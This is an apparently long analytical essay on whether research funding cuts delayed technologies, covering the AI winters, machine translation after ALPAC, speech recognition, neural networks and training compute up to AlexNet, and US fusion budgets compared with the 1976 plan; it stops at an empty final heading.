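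Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of digitised English-language books during the 1970s.

All this is good evidence that interest in AI was growing, but weaker evidence about research effort. Joining a society costs little, and many members may have been students or programmers who wanted to follow the field. There were also far more potential members, since American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. The word counts are an even poorer guide to funding. Their growth stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was funding AI research generously.

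Haigh accepts that any slowdown at DARPA hit a few elite laboratories hardest. He suggests that researchers from those laboratories, who gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, shaped how the whole field remembers the decade. The leading laboratories could well have lost money while smaller groups gained enough to offset the loss.

Such a shift would delay a technology only if the smaller groups could not do the work that the large laboratories had given up. That was a real possibility in the 1970s, because much of the research needed computers that few universities could afford. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 conference, which could mean either that newcomers had not replaced them or that the elite laboratories had not lost very much.

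SIGART's growth is weak evidence about Britain, where Howe and Bundy remember a serious decline. Bushell's later account matches their recollections. So the evidence for a first winter is much stronger for British basic research than for American AI as a whole.

### The expert systems boom and its collapse

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote their reasoning as rules, tested the rules on sample cases and corrected the mistakes. The best-known commercial example was XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for its machines. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Private investors funded companies selling expert systems, and Hart recalled that at one point a new company seemed to appear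 every week.

Governments also spent heavily, largely because they feared Japanese competition. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion plan, according to a preprint by Galanos, *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. The planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computer hardware improved.

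The commercial market failed first of all because the products were expensive to keep running. Companies that bought expert systems to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, particularly as a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which moved from university and company laboratories into start-ups at about the same time. The database companies thrived, so a general lack of money for new software is unlikely to explain the collapse of expert systems.

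The boom had also created a market for Lisp machines, costly workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Two of the companies that sold them had come out of MIT. The market collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose workstations became fast enough to run Lisp well. The collapse ruined manufacturers, but researchers could now buy similar computing power for less, so counting the lost sales as lost research would exaggerate how far research effort fell.

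Strategic Computing shrank at about the same time. Its work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and general budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its main effort to build an autonomous land vehicle. In 1989 it considered a second phase for 1990 to 1995, with "software" replacing "machine intelligence" in the programme's goals. Galanos, drawing on a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, reports that DARPA never released this plan and turned many of the projects into separate practical applications. DARPA redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical calculation.

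The $1 billion was planned spending, so it does not measure how much DARPA spent or later withdrew. An agency's recorded spending on AI also falls if it stops describing a project as machine intelligence, even if the same people continue the same work. McDermott foresaw this in 1984, when his worst case included researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. Strategic Computing left out neural networks, so cutting the programme probably took little money directly from neural network researchers, who often avoided the AI label after earlier disputes.

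Some projects found other backers. Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to give a computer a broad store of everyday knowledge, began in 1983 at an industrial research consortium. When the consortium started to break up in 1994, the project moved to a private company, which continues to develop it.

### How deep the second winter was

Haigh calls the years after the boom a two-decade slump. His main evidence is again Google's count of words in books. Mentions of artificial intelligence surged in the 1980s, then fell to less than a third of their peak frequency by 2010. Mentions of expert systems fell even faster. He also notes that between 1995 and 2010 nobody won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work in AI.

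Unlike his account of the 1970s, this one contains no membership or conference figures, so readers cannot compare the two periods on the measure he uses to reject the first winter. Much of the peak in the word count also came from commercial excitement about expert systems, which makes the later fall look deeper than any fall in research. The prizes are a poor measure of funding because committees honour work long after it is done. AI also won no Turing Awards between 1975 and 1994, a period that includes the boom.

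AI teaching held up well. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics as one of the nine core areas of computer science, and the ACM's 1991 model curriculum included the subject for all students. Haigh studied at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, where four academics specialised in AI and the university funded doctoral students in the subject. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh concedes that AI was probably more resilient in universities than the decline in discussion suggests.

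Yearly counts of AI papers would measure research more directly than mentions in books, but they would also depend on what researchers called their work. From the 1980s onwards, researchers worked on neural networks under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". A search for papers on "artificial intelligence" would miss much of this work and overstate the decline. A sound count would have to follow the same people or research problems as the labels changed.

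The table gives the evidence for the size of each cut. It lists the collapse of the expert systems market separately because that was not a research funder's decision.

| Episode | Funder | Years | Evidence of size | Who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI after the Lighthill report | Science Research Council | 1973 to about 1983 | Basic research money "dried up" (Bushell); Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 to 15 academics once funding returned | Edinburgh, mainly in automated reasoning; Longuet-Higgins at Sussex |
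| American AI in the 1970s | DARPA | From about 1973 | Stricter military conditions; any losses fell mainly on a few elite laboratories, while SIGART membership nearly tripled | The elite laboratories, on stricter terms; a growing number of smaller groups |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | From 1987 | A ten-year plan for $1 billion; DARPA dropped the land vehicle and never released the second phase | Component projects, as separate applications |
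| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Private investors and corporate customers | From the late 1980s | Collapse of both markets | Cyc, in a private company from 1994; university departments |

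## When machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks arrived

Machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks all lost American research funding in the 1960s or 1970s, and all three later came into everyday use. Their histories show what researchers still lacked when the funding ended and who continued the work without it. That is enough to judge roughly whether steadier funding would have made each technology available sooner. The ranges of delay below are such judgements, not measurements.

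### Machine translation

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on translation by computer for about ten years, mainly because they wanted to read Russian. In April 1964 a joint group of the three agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to examine the work. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reviews the committee's report, published in November 1966.

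ALPAC found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Machine translation did not save time. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took 109 days to deliver a document through its translation system, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for readers. Outside translators took at least 65 days. In ALPAC's tests, people needed about twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a good human translation. When the committee counted readers' time as a cost, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

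ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but he objects to the committee's remark that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable sentences than the systems of 1964. The 1954 program could translate only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later ones had to translate general scientific text that nobody had prepared for them. ALPAC also considered only the American government's need for Russian, and ignored other languages and commercial users.

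The field was in difficulty before the report. Two members of the committee had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Projects at the Universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Anyone who compares the years before and after 1966 will therefore blame the report for some closures that came earlier.

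ALPAC put government spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks only $12 million to $13 million of that went to translation research in the United States, because the total also covered conferences, a British group, work on linguistics and a lot of computer equipment. The cut was close to total, but it ended a small programme, which on that estimate had averaged about $1.25 million a year.

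Some American work continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Khlyustova writes in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* that ALPAC's pessimism mainly affected the United States. Georgetown's system was already running at a European nuclear laboratory in Italy. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, was developing a program that led to Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Researchers in Montreal built a system that began translating public weather forecasts in the later 1970s. Even so, Hutchins estimates that the report led to about ten years of neglect in the United States and about twenty years without substantial government funding.

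All these systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written. In the late 1980s a group at IBM tried a program that learned instead from sentences people had already translated, such as those in the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. The program used the paired sentences to estimate how likely each French word was to correspond to a given English word, and used English text alone to estimate which words tend to follow which. To translate a French sentence, it looked for the English sentence that best fitted both sets of probabilities.

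Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, describe this statistical approach as a revival of ideas from the 1950s. Claude Shannon published the underlying theory in 1948, after several years at Bell Labs, where Pierce also worked. So the basic idea was about 40 years old when IBM applied it to translation. Early researchers could not have done much with it, because their computers had too little memory and retrieved data slowly, as Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*. They also had few large collections of machine-readable text. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies such collections to researchers, dates only from 1992.

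Once the data and computers were available, the field changed quickly. Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at the main conferences in 1990 were statistical, and that almost all were ten years later. The speed of the change suggests that something other than a lack of money for translation research had been holding the field back.

Steady funding after 1966 would mostly have bought more dictionaries and rules. It might have brought the practical rule-based systems of the 1980s forward by three to eight years, since they depended more on long work than on new computers. For good translation of general text, a delay of zero to five years seems more likely, with five years possible only if funders would have supported the right kind of research. In a statement added to the report, Pierce asked the National Science Foundation to fund computational linguistics on a fairly large scale,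 because experiments with small dictionaries and little text had proved deceptive. If an agency had spent the 1970s collecting translated text, IBM's researchers could have started sooner. But the committee's formal recommendations did not include that kind of research, and the rule-based projects had little reason to do it.

### Speech recognition

Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 published letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?". He argued that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and he likened many of those working on the problem to "mad inventors". Bell Labs, where researchers had built machines to recognise spoken digits in the 1950s, largely stopped speech recognition work for several years.

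In 1971, by contrast, Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a programme called Speech Understanding Research against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for five more. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers proposed a more modest goal of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

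HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA cancelled the second phase, which would have cost another $15 million at the same yearly rate. The disagreement over how to measure the results contributed a good deal to this decision, so the case is better evidence about the effect of cutting funding than the ALPAC case, where the technology was plainly doing badly.

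The most useful idea to come out of the programme, using probabilities to recognise speech, had already been taken up elsewhere. James and Janet Baker had moved to Carnegie Mellon as students to work on speech. Most groups there and elsewhere tried to give the computer knowledge of grammar, of the speaker and of what the speaker might want to say, but the Bakers relied on probabilities. Their program compared the sounds it received with the sounds of known words, and used the odds of one word following another to choose between similar candidates. This was an early use of hidden Markov models, which treat the words as an unseen sequence and work out which sequence most probably produced the sounds. The method soon outperformed its rivals.

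In 1975 the Bakers finished their doctorates and went to IBM, one of very few organisations then working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and when Exxon gave up speech recognition they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984 and gave Dragon its first contract in 1986. Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT and the contractor BBN, which had all taken part in the 1970s, joined the new effort. The field's researchers had not dispersed during the eight-year pause, so the later teams had little to relearn.

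The new programme differed from the old one in its tests. Each year, DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards gave every group the same data and tasks and compared the results. Participants quickly copied whatever worked best. The tests also helped keep the programme funded, because Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who championed them, could show his superiors steady improvement. However, the National Research Council notes that the tests may have led researchers to try fewer approaches.

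If DARPA had paid for the second phase in 1976, shared tests might have begun several years sooner, which is a good argument for estimating a longer delay. But DARPA and the researchers agreed the new rules so carefully because of the dispute over the old programme. Without that dispute, the researchers might have continued into the second phase with loose tests and learned less from them.

Computers were also far too slow. At IBM, the Bakers' program for a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode one sentence on a System 370, a large mainframe. If the sentence lasted four seconds, the program was 900 times too slow for live dictation:

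3,600 seconds / 4 seconds = 900

Closing the gap through hardware alone takes 9.8 doublings of speed, since 2^9.8 is about 900. At one doubling every two years, that is just under 20 years. The Bakers worked at IBM from 1975 to 1979, so the same program would have run in real time on a comparable machine sometime between 1995 and 1999. Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, its first general dictation program for continuous speech, in July 1997.

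The close match makes the calculation look more accurate than it is. NaturallySpeaking ran on a desktop computer instead of a mainframe and recognised 23,000 words instead of 1,000, so better methods must have contributed a lot. But hardware clearly affected the timing. Dragon had demonstrated dictation on a personal computer in 1988, though users had to pause between words. The Bakers set up a team to build a continuous version in late 1993, when they realised that desktop machines would soon be fast enough. IBM released a rival product a month after theirs, which suggests that both companies had been waiting for the same hardware.

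Money alone did not guarantee progress later. Church and Liberman cite 1997 and 2003 surveys of speech experts, conducted during a long period of generous funding. In both years the experts thought various achievements were about a decade away.

Zero to three years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay to continuous dictation on a personal computer. The delay could have been longer if IBM had also stopped, since the Bakers would then have had few places to continue their work. The pause probably had even less effect on voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, released in 2011, which needed smartphones and much larger collections of recorded speech.

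### How much money neural networks lost

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on its own signal. The network learns from examples by adjusting these weights. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a network with a simple procedure for learning its weights. The procedure worked for one layer of adjustable connections, but researchers had no good way to train several layers, which harder problems require.

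In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of single-layer networks. They also judged that networks with more layers were unlikely to do much better. Olazaran (1991) interviewed people on both sides for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most of the retreat from neural networks came before the book, which is usually said to have ended the research. SRI's researchers abandoned their neural network project in 1966, when its funding ran out, and moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow's group had already turned to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning method worked well. Of the main American groups, only Rosenblatt's was still building perceptrons in 1969.

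The book may still have hardened attitudes. Olazaran quotes Papert as recalling that the two men were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the belief that they had proved neural networks hopeless owed much to the growing power of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules.

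Rosenblatt's main backer, and perhaps his only one, was the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, an official there, recalled that ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at the time, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never obtained money on ARPA's scale. But Richard O'Brien, a senior colleague at Cornell University, said after Rosenblatt's death in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until shortly before. O'Brien blamed the drop in funding on the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military agencies to research with a direct military use. Denicoff's and O'Brien's recollections differ on how much funding Rosenblatt had, and Olazaran could not establish when it fell.

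Some of the loss was therefore money that Rosenblatt had hoped for but never received, which is not a funding withdrawal in the sense used here. Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, so other research suffered along with perceptrons.

Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, did not think a larger grant would have helped. He said a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s, before manufacturers could put many thousands of components on a chip. Denicoff was also sceptical, because he believed that any research programme makes most of its progress in its first few years. Both men had worked for the agency that declined to pay for a bigger machine, so they had some interest in believing it would have failed. They were probably right about the machine, but the field's main problem was how to train networks with several layers, and researchers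 could work on that with pencil, paper and a modest computer.

The solution was backpropagation, in which the program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Paul Werbos described the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it only became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which also described many possible uses.

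A larger field would probably have noticed Werbos's work, or found the method independently, before 1986, but it would still have had to wait for better computers to make much use of it. If the computation available for an experiment doubled about every 21 months, a typical 1986 network needed about 100 times the computation that was usual in 1974, but only 10 times what was usual in 1980. Researchers could have made up a tenfold gap by running their programs for longer. The neglect of the 1970s therefore seems to have delayed small, useful networks by roughly two to eight years.

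### The lean years before 2012

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s. Church and Liberman attribute this to statistical methods that promised better results and were easier to analyse mathematically. Interest faded gradually, and it is hard to identify a single funder who caused the decline. Much of the money went to rival methods that solved real problems, so AI as a whole lost less work than neural network research did.

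Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were among those who continued working on neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together scientists from different universities, began supporting a programme on neural computation that Hinton directed and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio joined. CIFAR paid for meetings and some research, but universities employed most of the participants, so one cannot credit it with everything they did. It probably mattered because it kept a small group in contact and gave younger researchers a reason to join an unpopular field.

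In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a better way to train networks with many layers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network, later called AlexNet, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. It won by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks soon afterwards.

### What the 2012 network would have needed earlier

The best argument that low funding made little difference is that no one could have trained such a network much sooner. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) provides data to check this. It collects estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, for 123 notable systems since 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. The trend line reached about 2 × 10^14 operations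 by 2010. A separate trend line for systems from 2012 onwards starts at about 10^17 operations, which can serve as an estimate of the compute a 2012-style network needed.

Working backwards from 2010, the typical amount of compute in year Y was:

2 × 10^14 / 2^((2010 − Y) / 1.775)

For 2000, there are 10 / 1.775 = 5.63 doublings, a factor of about 50. A typical notable system of that year therefore used 4 × 10^12 operations, and the 2012 network needed 25,000 times as many.

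The last column of the table gives the cost of one training run, assuming that it was $1,000 in 2012, an invented round figure, and that the amount of computing available for a given price also doubled every 21.3 months. The price in 2000 is then 2^(12 / 1.775) = 108 times the 2012 price.

| Year | Operations used by a typical notable system | How many times more the 2012 network needed | Cost of one run, if $1,000 in 2012 |
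|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 61 million | $267 million |
| 1990 | 8.1 × 10^10 | 1.2 million | $5.4 million |
| 2000 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 25,000 | $108,000 |
| 2010 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 500 | $2,200 |

The network was not feasible in 1980. In 1990 a single run would have cost more than DARPA spent in a year on its whole speech programme in the 1970s, and researchers usually need many runs before a network works. By 2000 a hundred runs would have cost about $11 million, which was a lot for a university group but possible for a government agency or a large company.

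The obstacle looks bigger in the third column than in the fourth because most researchers before 2010 used far less compute than they could have bought. Between 2010 and 2012 hardware became only about twice as good for its price, yet the trend lines for training compute differ by a factor of 500. Part of that gap comes from how Sevilla and colleagues fitted the lines. When they included systems from 2010 and 2011 in the earlier trend, it ended at 3 × 10^15, and they saw no sudden jump in the data. But much of the increase must have come from researchers deciding to use more hardware and to use it differently. They could have done so earlier if they had expected it to improve their results.

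The estimates are rough in other ways too. If the network needed ten times as much compute as assumed here, the dates would move by six years. The cost column probably also understates the difficulty in 2000, when graphics processors were hard to program for anything except graphics. AlexNet's designers trained it on these chips, which were developed for video games and are much faster than ordinary processors at the arithmetic of neural networks.

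Data was another obstacle. AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs, each labeled with the object in it. Researchers had collected the pictures from the web and paid people online to check the labels. The web was only about to take off in 1995, as Church and Liberman point out, so nobody could have assembled such a collection cheaply in 1990. It became practical in the early or mid-2000s, and a better-funded field might have started building one then, a few years before it did.

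### Whether more researchers could have managed with less

Funding might also have reduced the compute the technology needed. Better methods require fewer operations for the same result, and a field with more people would presumably have found some of those methods earlier.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows how much compute a better method can save by comparing two language model designs. The older one, the LSTM, reads text piece by piece and carries a memory forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the pieces of a passage with one another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At the amounts of compute common in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

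At the pace before 2010, a 7.9-fold saving in computation equals 5.3 years of hardware progress, and a 29-fold saving equals 8.6 years. If twice as many researchers in the 1990s had found even one improvement of this size for images, the 2012 result could have come in about 2007 or earlier, provided they also had the photographs.

In the same experiments, the transformer's advantage shrinks as the amount of compute falls, which is a reason for doubt. Researchers with the computers of the 1990s would have gained less from a similar invention, and might have dropped it after disappointing tests. LeCun, whom Church and Liberman quote, says that people find ways to dismiss good ideas when hardware is too slow. Some other improvements do not depend on scale this way. Changing the optimiser, the rule a program uses to adjust the weights, gave about the same advantage whether the model was small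 or large, so a bigger field could have discovered and recognised such improvements early. Applying these results directly to the 1990s is risky, however, because the comparison starts at 10^16 operations, thousands of times more than a typical notable system used in 2000, and it covers text, not images.

More researchers might also have persuaded someone to build suitable chips. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* explains that these would have been expensive because a chip that imitates a network needs many circuits working at once, and therefore much more silicon than an ordinary computer, which uses one small circuit again and again. The graphics processor solved this problem because millions of people bought one to play games. Neural network researchers would have struggled to create a market of that size, even with generous funding.

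AlexNet was close to a test of an old design on new hardware. It used backpropagation, which was well known by 1986, and a type of network that LeCun had developed in the late 1980s to read handwritten digits. Its designers added several newer techniques, but the basic design was more than 20 years old. At about the same time, a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber also used graphics processors and got excellent results on traffic signs. The age of the design and the Swiss results both suggest that the field had mainly lacked hardware and data.

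Low support in the 1990s and early 2000s probably delayed the 2012 result by one to seven years. The estimate is one year if we assume that a better-funded field would have waited for the same graphics processors and photographs. It is seven if we assume that a sponsor would have paid many times the 2012 price for computing, started collecting pictures as soon as the web made it practical, and funded enough researchers to find a few large savings. The cuts of the late 1960s probably contributed very little to the delay. Even if they held up backpropagation by eight years, researchers had the method in 1986, well over a decade before they could have afforded to train AlexNet.

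## Schedules compared with outcomes: fusion, a particle collider and an Ebola vaccine

Nobody in the 1960s wrote down when machine translation or neural networks would arrive if funding continued, so historians have to guess. For some technologies, though, researchers published a dated plan before the money disappeared. Subtracting the planned date from the actual one gives a schedule gap, and people often treat the whole gap as the delay. But large projects also run late when funders pay for everything, so the gap has two parts:

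actual date − planned date = delay caused by the cut + lateness that would have occurred anyway

Suppose a machine was scheduled to start in 2000 but started in 2015 after its funder cut the budget. If similar projects with full funding usually run six years late, the cut caused about nine of the 15 years of delay. The planners' earlier forecasts and similar projects that kept their funding give some idea of how late a project would have been anyway.

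### The five funding paths of 1976

ERDA's 1976 fusion plan suits this method unusually well because it gave dates for several levels of funding, which the planners called "Logics".

| Path | How the programme would run | Total cost from fiscal 1978, in 1978 dollars | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at "an arbitrary level", to gain basic understanding | No total given | Might never be built |
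| Logic II | Budgets grow, but new projects wait until there is money | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| Logic III (reference case) | New projects start when the science justifies them | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once, with money a secondary limit | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request granted immediately | $20.1 billion | About 1990 |

By these figures, the slower Logic II would have cost more than Logic IV because the laboratories would have had to pay their running costs for 12 more years. Logic V would have been the most expensive because it included many more machines, especially for designs other than the tokamak.

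On the reference path, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981 and burn deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily. A larger machine would follow in 1985 to test ignition, the point at which the plasma stays hot without outside heating. An experimental reactor would produce net electricity in 1991, followed by the demonstration reactor in 1998.

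These dates depended on good results. With the same funding, the planners expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if the physics and engineering went well, and in 2005 if they went badly. If the results were poor enough, the planners set no date and planned only a reassessment in 1982. The ten-year gap between the good and bad cases is longer than the seven-year gap between Logics II and III, so by the planners' own figures, how well the research went could affect the date more than the choice between those two budgets.

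### What Congress paid

Rowberg lists the fusion appropriation for every year from 1951 to 2000. In real terms, the budget grew almost sixfold between fiscal 1973 and its peak in 1977. The yearly appropriation rose from $312 million in 1977 to $471 million in 1984, but after inflation it bought 9% less. By 1998 the budget was worth 30% of its 1977 value.

The next table converts Rowberg's figures into 1978 dollars, so that they can be compared with the plan.

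| Fiscal year | Actual budget ($ million) | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 325 | 303 | 410 |
| 1982 | 322 | 403 | 755 |
| 1986 | 231 | 506 | 794 |
| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 |
| 1994 | 161 | 689 | 1,030 |
| 1998 | 99 | 683 | 654 |

The programme's funding started slightly above Logic II and fell below it in fiscal 1980. From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, 29% of the cost of the reference path. On that path, the laboratories would have spent the same sum by 1985.

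Congress tried to speed up the programme with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980. The Act set a target of 1990 for a large engineering device and 2000 for a demonstration plant. According to *Starpower* (1987), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, it also recommended doubling the fusion budget in real terms within seven years. Congress never appropriated the money. Oil prices fell in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration thought industry should pay for energy demonstration projects. The administration cut solar research heavily but at first requested more money for fusion, which it regarded as long-term science. Its requests for fusion fell sharply from fiscal 1986.

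The first major loss was the magnetic mirror programme. Magnetic mirrors, the main alternative to the tokamak, hold plasma in a tube with strong magnetic fields at each end. Robert Conn, a fusion engineer who sat on a government review of the fusion programme around 1980, recalls in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (1999) that the Department of Energy spent close to $400 million on a large mirror machine at Livermore, commissioned it, and immediately cancelled the mirror programme because it could not afford to run both that machine and TFTR. In the early 1990s the department dropped the Compact Ignition Tokamak, which would have tested ignition at an estimated cost of about $360 million. After the cut of fiscal 1996, it also gave up a planned successor to TFTR. TFTR itself closed in 1997, and in 1998 Congress took the United States out of ITER, an international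 project to build a much larger tokamak.

Technical problems as well as lack of money contributed to these closures. Smaller mirror machines had performed worse than expected, so Livermore's might have disappointed too. But the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1987 that poor technical results had not caused the fall in the overall budget. This makes fusion a better test of the effect of funding than British AI after Lighthill, where the funder doubted the research itself. The distinction is weaker for the late 1980s, because Rowberg thinks Congress lost enthusiasm then partly because it realised that a commercial plant was still several decades away.

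### The "fusion never" chart

A popular online chart compares the actual budget with the paths in the 1976 plan. The actual budget lies below a flat line at the 1978 level of spending, labelled "fusion never". The budget figures are broadly right. In Rowberg's series, real spending was lower than in fiscal 1978 in every later year up to 2000.

The label is less accurate, because ERDA's planners wrote only "might never", and elsewhere in the same volume they expected Logic I to produce a demonstration reactor "far out in time". They begin their yearly cost tables with Logic II and do not mention the 1978 budget when they describe Logic I.

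The chart is persuasive because the arithmetic behind it is so stark. Suppose that the $15.5 billion of the reference path really was the amount of work required, and that a dollar buys the same progress whenever it is spent. By the end of fiscal 1998 the programme still needed $11 billion, and it was receiving $99 million a year:

11,000 / 99 = 111 years

The demonstration reactor would then start in 2109. This calculation leaves out all research outside the United States and assumes that the planners were right about the cost and difficulty, which their record gives reasons to doubt.

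### Dates that slipped while the money grew

In September 1979 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), warned in *Fusion* that fusion officials' forecasts had repeatedly been too optimistic. In the 1950s people expected a demonstration reactor within ten years. In 1973 officials of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, said they were slightly ahead of schedule and would prove breakeven in the late 1970s. Breakeven is the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to create the conditions for it. By 1979 scientists expected to reach it in the mid-1980s.

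So in six years the forecast date slipped by about six years, while the real budget grew more than fivefold. A shortage of money can hardly explain that delay. Some of it may have been the normal wait for new equipment, since a machine approved in 1976 could not produce results in 1979, but the officials who made the forecasts knew how long machines took to build.

The government funded TFTR to completion, so its forecasts can be checked against what happened. The construction schedule was fairly reliable. ERDA expected the machine to start in mid-1981, and by 1979 the date had moved to March 1982. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half after the original date, which is good for such a complicated machine. The forecast of the physics was unreliable. TFTR's designers expected it to reach breakeven, but it never did. According to Rowberg, the largest tokamaks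 had by 2000 released at most about 0.6 times as much power as went into heating the plasma. A working reactor would need a ratio above 10.

GAO also complained that the Department of Energy's budget requests mentioned commercial reactors without explaining how uncertain they were. ERDA's planners were not necessarily being dishonest, but they needed Congress's approval, which gave them a reason to offer an early date. A programme that promised a reactor for 2040 would have been harder to fund during an oil crisis.

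### Fusion programmes that kept their money

Europe and Japan built their own large tokamaks, JET and JT-60, in the same period and kept them running while the American programme was shrinking. By 2000, according to Rowberg, each had a considerably larger fusion programme than the United States, but neither has a fusion power plant today. If American budget cuts had been the only obstacle, Europe or Japan should have made much more progress than the United States.

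They pulled only slightly ahead in experiments, and the comparison is limited because no country spent money on the scale of the reference path. Europe and Japan also relied on ITER for their next big step, so American decisions could affect them. ITER began with a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the partners hoped to decide on construction in 1998. They postponed the decision, partly because new tokamak theory had raised doubts about the design, and Congress cited their hesitation when it withdrew the United States from the project. The United States later rejoined.

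In laser fusion, lasers or other beams compress a tiny pellet of fuel until it fuses. The work has military uses, and the American programme drew its money from the defence side of the Department of Energy. Stephen Dean, who led the task force that wrote much of the 1976 plan, says in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that laser fusion did considerably better than magnetic fusion. By Conn's account, laser fusion's budget grew from almost nothing in 1970 to about $200 million a year by the end of the 1980s.

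The dates for laser fusion slipped as well. In 1975 officials told Congress that it would break even in fiscal 1978. When Dean wrote in 2004, the Livermore laboratory was building the National Ignition Facility, a laser costing several billion dollars, and aimed to ignite a pellet in about 2010. In December 2022 a pellet there released more energy than the laser had delivered to it, about 12 years late even though the laboratory had the machine and the money.

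Conn recalls that laser scientists had been asking for a machine of that size since the mid-1980s, and that the department resisted until the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. A lack of money therefore also explains some of the 44 years between the first promised date and the result, which makes the earlier part of the wait harder to interpret. But the 12 years after 2010 are good evidence of how late a funded fusion project can be.

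### What the fusion cuts may have cost

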